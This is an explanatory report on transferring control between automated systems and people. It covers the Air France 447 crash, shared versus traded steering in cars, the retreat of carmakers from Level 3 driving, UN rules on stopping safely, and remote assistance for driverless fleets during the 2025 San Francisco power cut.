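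The crew also struggled to understand the situation, but much of the complexity was inside the cockpit. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the pilots got no message saying so. Instead, a screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the list kept changing. An alert about the aircraft's altitude sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Both pilots recognised a problem with the speeds, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. When they had practised it a few months earlier, the simulator had shown no such list of faults. A single clear message might have removed much of the confusion, even in the same weather.

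At that altitude, the range of safe actions was narrow. The usual display showed a maximum speed only about 10 knots above cruising speed and a lowest recommended speed about 30 knots below it. The BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. The simulation was valid only for about the first 50 seconds, but in that time small corrections to keep the wings level would probably have been enough. The pilot narrowed his options most by raising the nose, which made the aircraft climb at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lose the speed it needed to stay in the air.

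The right action then became much less obvious, partly because of the aircraft's design. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, disappeared and reappeared, and at times showed a nose-up command. The computers also rejected the sensor readings needed for the stall warning when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped deep in the stall. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

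Training may have added to the confusion. A stalling A330 shakes, but the pilots' training and some of their documents also associated shaking with flying too fast. At one point, the pilot reduced thrust and tried to extend the speed brakes. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude.

The accident fits the fourth premise best. The ice that stopped the autopilot working also took away the pilots' speed readings, so they had to take over without the information the autopilot had lacked. They were also flying at night, in cloud and turbulence, with no visible horizon to show them that the nose was too high.

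#### Thirteen other crews

The BEA examined 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. All of them happened in cloud, with some turbulence, and the autopilot disconnected every time. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases. None of the crews appears to have followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but all 13 aircraft stayed within the limits of safe flight. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitude varied by only about 1,000 feet.

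These cases support the claim that the machine tends to reach its limits in bad conditions. They also show that a sudden handover in bad conditions does not always cause a crash. Most of the pilots concentrated on keeping the aircraft steady until the readings returned.

Thirteen successes do not show that the situation was safe. Even if one crew in five lost control, 13 successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The BEA had also chosen cases for which it could get adequate records. Still, the comparison is a reason to look less at the weather and more at what the Air France pilots did with the controls, and why.

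#### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary and usually brief reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected, and it can last until they make sense of the change. A startled pilot may jerk the controls, while a surprised one may fly smoothly but act on a mistaken idea of what is happening.

The BEA thought that startle and the pilot's lack of practice at high altitude helped explain his abrupt first movements. It had more trouble explaining why he kept the nose up. He may have been absorbed in levelling the wings, or still acting on his earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. The Flight Safety Foundation also describes startle as important but not the only problem.

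An autopilot that disconnects on a calm night can surprise a crew, perhaps more than one that disconnects while they are already working hard. The BEA regarded the Air France pilots' surprise as normal and attributed it partly to the contrast between the alarm and the slow pace of cruising flight. Complexity matters more afterwards, when people who have lost their understanding of the situation have to rebuild it. On a quiet road they may need only a glance, but the Air France pilots had to choose between conflicting alarms and instruments while the aircraft was getting harder to recover.

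Ordinary simulator training does little to prepare people for this, because trainees often know roughly which failure is coming. The BEA recommended regular practice in manually handling an approaching stall, including at high altitude. It also asked regulators to consider requiring an instrument that shows the angle at which the wings meet the air. That instrument would have given the crew direct evidence of the stall even while their speed readings were wrong, though they would still have had to look at it and believe it.

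## Alternatives to a sudden switch to manual control

The Air France co-pilots went from supervising an autopilot to flying by hand in a single step, with almost no warning and no explanation. Designers have several ways to avoid such a sudden handover, but each relies on something that may be missing when the system reaches its limit.

| Design | What happens at the limit | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
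| Prepared handover | The machine slows down, explains the problem and hands over in steps | Enough warning |
| Shared control | The person is already steering together with the machine | A person willing to keep steering |
| No middle level | Nobody has to rescue the machine, because it either assists or does the whole job | Patience until it can do the whole job |
| Stopping alone | The machine brings itself to a halt | A safe place to stop |
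| Remote help | Someone elsewhere advises the machine or drives it | A connection and a free operator |

### Preparing the person before the transfer

A staged handover spreads the transfer over time. The car can begin by asking the driver to look up, which led to earlier braking in Lu and colleagues' experiment, and it can slow down while it waits. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a blocked lane 300 metres ahead, and the driver takes control 5 seconds later. If the car has held its speed, 150 metres remain. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 112.5 metres, so the driver has 1.25 seconds before they must brake. If the car has been slowing at 1 m/s², its speed is 25 m/s and 162.5 metres remain. Stopping now takes only 78 metres, so the driver has 3.4 seconds before they must brake.

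The car could also return control in parts, for example by letting the driver steer while it still manages the gap to the vehicle ahead. But each stage adds a mode for the driver to track. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists mode errors, in which someone acts as if the machine were in a different mode, among the known pitfalls of automation. A driver who wrongly believes the car is still handling the brakes may be worse off than one who received full control at once.

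An explanation can help a driver find the problem faster. "Lane closed ahead, car on your left" identifies the hazard and rules out moving left, whereas "Take over" does neither. In related robotics work, Aaquib Tabrez and colleagues built a robot that infers from a person's choices which part of a shared task they have misunderstood, then explains that part. They tested it on a collaborative game, which is very different from motorway driving. The evidence from driving is modest, since requests that indicated where the hazard was did not speed up takeovers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis.

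Explanations also take time. At an ordinary speaking pace, the seven words about the closed lane last nearly 3 seconds, so a longer message could use up a short time budget. A monitor that detects only unusual values inside a neural network can't identify a reason for the driver. The message could instead state that the system is uncertain, which at least would not send the driver looking for the wrong thing.

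A car can also plan around the chance that its driver isn't ready. Let r be the probability that the driver is ready. Suppose that handing over to a ready driver ends badly 1% of the time, handing over to an unready one 20% of the time, and stopping on the shoulder 3% of the time. The car should hand over only if

0.01r + 0.2(1 − r) < 0.03, or r > 89%.

If there is no shoulder, and stopping in the lane ends badly 10% of the time, the threshold drops to 53%. The system should therefore hand control to the same half-attentive driver on one stretch of road and not on another. These figures are invented, and the hard part is estimating r. In the Philadelphia crash, for example, the monitor rated a drunk driver as attentive.

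People already have procedures for handing control to each other. When one pilot hands over the controls, they say so aloud and the other confirms it, so that exactly one of them is always flying. A car can copy this by continuing to drive until the driver has clearly taken over, and Regulation 157 already requires a version of this. This avoids a period in which nobody is driving, but a confirmation doesn't show that the driver has understood the scene. The plant operators Bainbridge describes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to gain that understanding. A ship's officer with 20 minutes to spare could describe the surrounding traffic back to the system and have it correct any mistakes, but a driver with 10 seconds would not have time.

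### Steering together or taking turns

If the transfer of control is the problem, the driver could keep steering throughout. De Winter and colleagues use two terms that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank defined in 1978. A person and a computer are "trading" control when they do the same task at different times, and "sharing" it when they do the task at the same time. All the handovers described in the earlier sections are examples of trading control.

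The form of sharing that they debate is haptic, meaning that it works through touch. A motor pushes the steering wheel towards the angle that the car prefers, and the driver can go along with the push or resist it. In a simple version, the push is

T = k(θ_car − θ_driver),

where the two angles are the one the car wants and the one the driver is holding, and k is the firmness. With k at 0.2 newton-metres per degree, a disagreement of 10 degrees produces a gentle 2 newton-metres. With k five times as large, the driver has to fight 10. A driver who feels the wheel pulling towards a closed lane learns at once that the car has misread the road, and can correct it without switching anything off.

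#### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink argues that drivers should share control with the car for as long as they remain responsible for its mistakes. Continuous contact should keep them aware of what the car is doing, preserve their skill and let them feel its limits. He contrasts driving with aviation, where handing control back and forth works because airlines select and train their pilots and pair them up, and because pilots usually have far more time to respond.

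His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed just before a curve without issuing a takeover request. Drivers who had been sharing control kept the car in its lane, while everyone who had been letting the automation drive went off the road.

#### De Winter's case for trading

De Winter replies that a sensor failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that sharing control brings little benefit the rest of the time. In one simulator experiment, drivers on a narrow road strayed an average of 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering manually and 7.4 when sharing control. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 km/h instead of 106, although the researchers could prevent this by weakening the guidance at high speed. If the car steers towards another lane when the driver wants to stay, the wheel will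 push against the driver's hands, and drivers who find this annoying may turn the system off. Nobody has shown that sharing control preserves skill, and research on learning movements suggests that physical guidance can hinder learning.

De Winter also cites a 2020 experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues on swerving to avoid a pedestrian. Sharing control caused collisions even when the automation was right, because the driver still had to steer correctly. From those results, he calculated what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%.

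| Who steers in the emergency | Expected collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Shared, with firm guidance | 55 |
| Shared, with gentle guidance | 228 |

By his reckoning, automation alone would still do better if it steered into danger a quarter of the time.

#### Where each side is right

Abbink excludes emergency systems from the dispute, arguing that nobody drives carelessly just because the car might brake for them at the last second. De Winter calls this moving the goalposts. The exclusion seems fair, though, because an emergency swerve lasts a second or two, while the out-of-the-loop problem develops over the hour beforehand. A car could share the steering all day and still override its driver in an emergency, so the table doesn't settle who should steer on an ordinary journey.

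Petermeijer, the third author, finds a gap in Abbink's case too, because there is little evidence that keeping their hands on the wheel makes drivers pay attention to the road. After long use, drivers might be physically engaged but inattentive. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' test-track study also had their hands on the wheel, although they were supervising the steering rather than sharing it.

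Petermeijer hypothesises that the best design depends on the surroundings. He proposes trading control on simple, structured roads, where the car can warn early and bring itself to safety. He favours sharing control in moderately complex places with poorly defined limits, because the driver can correct a mistake as it happens. In the most complicated traffic, he proposes that the driver steer unaided. Few experiments have compared trading and sharing using the same automation. In one that did, on a test track, the car steered too close to a parked vehicle, and drivers preferred correcting it through the wheel to switching it off and taking over.

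Some of these alternatives have reached the market. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes a supervised Mercedes system that lets drivers nudge the car through awkward situations that other systems would handle poorly.

### The cliff-edge principle

In *To automate or not to automate*, Mark Young and Neville Stanton (2023), ergonomists at the University of Southampton, propose holding automation back until it can take over a task completely, and then moving to full automation in one step. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle because, on a graph, human involvement stays high and then drops to zero. This avoids the intermediate levels of automation, at which people have little to do but must still be ready to take control.

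The principle allows some automation. Young and Stanton accept systems that handle a small part of a task, particularly a part that people do without thinking or cannot do at all, such as keeping a skidding car stable. They would use the remaining technology to inform drivers. For example, the sensors behind adaptive cruise control could show how fast the car is closing on the vehicle ahead while the driver controls the pedals. People judge closing speed poorly, so this would help them, and no handover would be needed because they would already be in control.

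The principle would avoid the dangerous middle range in Endsley's conundrum, but it would delay the release of automated systems. Young and Stanton expect the wait to last decades for driving, and they acknowledge modelling by Kalra and Groves in which automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They would also require perfect reliability before release, which would keep any real machine off the road forever. A usable version of the principle would allow a machine's release once its failures, with nobody there to catch them, did less harm than human drivers do.

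Even then, somebody has to supervise the machine while it is learning. Driverless-taxi companies have used paid test drivers for this. Skipping the middle level for the public moves the problem to a smaller group that a company can train, rotate and monitor.

#### Cummings against Level 3

Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, makes a more specific case against Level 3. Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge* summarises three situations in which she says a driver may have to take over within seconds. Faded lane markings, moisture in the air or a low sun may prevent the cameras from tracking the car's position. The vehicle ahead may change lanes and reveal a stationary obstacle. A sensor may also register a floating plastic bag as a solid object, making the car brake hard and forcing the traffic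 behind to react.

A defender of conditional automation can answer that all three situations are much less dangerous in a slow traffic jam. At 60 km/h, a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 35 metres, so it can deal with many sudden obstacles before its driver has looked up. The drivers in the Tesla crashes that Cummings cites for the second situation were supposed to be supervising, so those crashes show how badly a sensor can fail but are not evidence that Level 3 drivers take over badly.

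Level 3 is in one respect a more honest design than Level 2, because it lets people stop watching, which many do anyway, and requires the car to detect its own limits. If the manufacturer also accepts responsibility while the system is driving, it has a strong reason to restrict the conditions in which the system can be used. Abbink himself says that trading control becomes the better design at that point. The argument is sound for a system that can nearly always stop safely by itself, but it weakens as speeds rise, because the car needs its driver sooner and stopping is more dangerous.

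### Why three carmakers stepped back

The restrictions that make Level 3 defensible also made it hard to sell. In late 2021, Mercedes's Drive Pilot became the first Level 3 system in series production to win German approval. The early version worked on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h. It also required heavy, jammed traffic, clear daytime weather and a detailed map, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). German buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for it, and Americans paid $2,500 a year.

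An owner who spent half an hour a week in suitable traffic jams would use the system for 130 hours over five years. At the German prices, each hour of not watching the road would cost between €38 and €69.

The S-Class that Mercedes launched in January 2026 no longer offers Drive Pilot. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, told reporters in the autumn that the system had limited practical use, and that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs. Mercedes now plans to improve its Level 2 systems and go directly to Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars only after 2030.

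BMW has left its Level 3 system out of the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing it, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but shelved it before selling it because of cost, technical challenges and doubts about demand, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). In an analysis cited in the same article, the data company Mobility Global gives narrow operating conditions, high cost and infrequent use as reasons. A carmaker that takes over responsibility from the driver also has to pay for backup components and far more testing, and it takes on greater legal risk.

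None of these reported reasons involves a crash or evidence that drivers failed to take over. The companies therefore retreated for commercial reasons, which gives Cummings's safety argument little direct support. They have not adopted the cliff-edge principle either. They are investing in Level 2 systems that handle junctions, turns and traffic lights in cities, where a driver has to supervise a more capable machine in more complicated surroundings. Young and Stanton would regard that as a further move into the middle ground between manual driving and full automation.

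### Stopping without anyone's help

A machine that can always bring itself to safety does not need a person to respond in time, but engineers have had trouble defining "safety". BSI, the British standards body, changed its definition of *Minimal risk condition* in its vocabulary for automated vehicles. In January 2020, the term meant a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, it meant a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash. The later definition is easier to check, since anyone can see whether a car has stopped, but it no longer requires the risk to be as low as possible.

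A stopped car can be in great danger. The Honda in San Antonio was stationary when the Ford hit it. Suppose that a car stops in a motorway lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour and stays there for 20 minutes. If each of the 400 approaching drivers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing to avoid it, the chance of a collision is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 3.9%.

On a shoulder where the chance per vehicle is a hundred times smaller, it would be about 0.04%. These rates are invented, but the comparison shows why a car should continue to the shoulder if it can. Whether it can depends on what has failed. A car that has lost its forward sensors may be safer stopping in its lane than crossing another lane without them.

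A level crossing, a flooding underpass, a tunnel filling with smoke and the entrance to a fire station are bad places to stop even if no other road vehicle is likely to hit the car, and the car may not detect that it is in one of them. Stopping also shifts some of the risk to other drivers, who have to go around the car or wait behind it.

#### What the new UN rules require

The UN's new regulation on automated driving, numbered 185 in draft, uses the term "mitigated risk condition". The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, according to the UN notice.

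The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from those that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that a feature with a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must reach the mitigated risk condition by itself, so safety cannot depend on a takeover even where the rules allow one.

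The vehicle's final position is much less clearly defined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which the rules specify when a vehicle must reach the condition, but not how or in what final position. The vehicle is expected to stop completely with the parking brake on. Examples of acceptable outcomes range from stopping in the lane to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

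SAE's representatives found two weaknesses in the draft texts. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objects to a passage implying that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard, and proposes saying that both kinds must aim to stop somewhere safe and obey traffic rules. SAE's *ADS* (2026) notes that manufacturers would have to report a vehicle's failure to reach the condition, but not a vehicle that reached it in an unsafe place, so a fleet could regularly stop in live lanes and have nothing to report under that requirement.

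The January 2026 draft of the companion global regulation set a broader test, requiring a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", as Connected Automated Driving reported in *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Such a driver would not normally stop in the middle of a junction. But a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that the regulators chose to rely more on safety cases and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark. Whether a particular stopping strategy is good enough will therefore depend on the manufacturer's argument and on who examines it.

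### Advising a car and driving it from elsewhere

When a driverless car cannot reliably determine what to do, it can request help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person answers a question or suggests a route while the car keeps driving, so it still brakes for a cyclist the person has not noticed. In remote driving, the person operates the steering and brakes over a radio link.

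The connection matters much more for remote driving. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the car reacts 0.3 seconds later than it would to someone on board. In that time it travels about 4 metres at 50 km/h, and less than 1 metre at 10 km/h. Remote driving therefore suits driving slowly around a fallen branch better than joining a motorway. A varying delay is worse than a steady one, because the operator cannot learn to allow for it. If the connection drops, the car still has to stop by itself.

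A few seconds' delay in getting advice is acceptable as long as the car is waiting somewhere harmless. But the adviser, like a ship's operator on shore, has little information beyond the camera images, and hasn't been watching the situation develop. They may approve a manoeuvre that was safe when the picture was taken but no longer is. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3 metres in the 2 seconds the adviser might take to answer.

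Waymo's remote "fleet response" staff answer questions from its cars, while other driverless-taxi companies monitor or control their vehicles remotely to varying degrees, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cummings told the journal that regulators need to control how companies use such help.

#### How many people a fleet needs

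Remote help is affordable because one person can serve many cars. If n cars each make r requests an hour, and each request takes s hours to deal with, the average number of requests open at once is

a = n × r × s.

With 800 cars, 1.5 requests per car per hour and half a minute per request, a is 10. If the requests are independent and staff answer them immediately, the number open at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance that more than c are open is

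P(more than c) = 1 − Σ e⁻ᵃ aᵏ ÷ k!, summed from k = 0 to c.

For c = 20, this is about 0.16%, so 20 people could look after 800 cars, or 40 each, and hardly ever keep one waiting. Smaller fleets need more people per car because chance fluctuations are larger relative to a small average. A fleet of 80 cars would need about five people for similar service, or one for every 16 cars.

The calculation fails when the cars' requests have a common cause. Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each moving car now makes 6 requests an hour.

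| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute from 800 moving cars | 20 | 80 |
| Requests per minute that 20 people can answer | 40 | 40 |
| Cars stopped, once the queue settles | About 10 | About 400 |
| Typical time until a car can go on | Half a minute | 10 minutes |

The queue stops growing only because waiting cars make no further requests. It levels off when the 400 cars still moving make 40 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. By then half the fleet has stopped, although each moving car is making only four times as many requests as before. Assuming that requests were independent, the chance of even 40 being open at once was less than one in a trillion.

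Real conditions could be worse, because stopped cars block junctions and create more confusing situations in which other cars need help. Whatever stopped the cars may also disable the radio network or the operators' building. Remote driving would require even more operators, since each one is tied to a single car for as long as it needs to move.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described what happened to the 829 cars it operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

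Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns. The cars could also request confirmation from a remote adviser that it was safe to go, and they waited until they got an answer. They detected dark signals as early as noon, and for the first few hours this worked without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed, which left some cars waiting at junctions. At about 5.55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and worked to park the cars or return them to their depots.

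Fortune (2025) described videos of cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, including some in the middle of a junction, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, but notes that this overstates the number of cars stranded at dark traffic lights because it includes stops for congestion and other ordinary reasons. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

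The city's figures match that count. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which is 4% of 1,593. But even a small percentage of stops can do serious harm. SFCTA also reported that at least three cars had directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself.

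In many cases, the cars were apparently able to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each check made sense for a single car, but when hundreds of cars requested one, there were too few people to respond, even though the software could mostly handle the crossings.

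Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars told of a regional power cut "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One human decision now covers the whole fleet, so cars no longer have to queue for help with dark signals during a regional power cut. But a person no longer checks each case, so the cars have to handle dark junctions well enough on their own.

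An earthquake could leave cars on different streets needing different kinds of help, so no single instruction would work for all of them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled cars could get in the way during a disaster. Extra remote staff would not help cars that have lost their connection. A car could instead request help before it enters a junction, while it still has room to pull over, and leave the traffic lane if no reply comes within a set time. City officials could test this in a drill by cutting off the remote staff without notice and counting how many cars block an ambulance's route.
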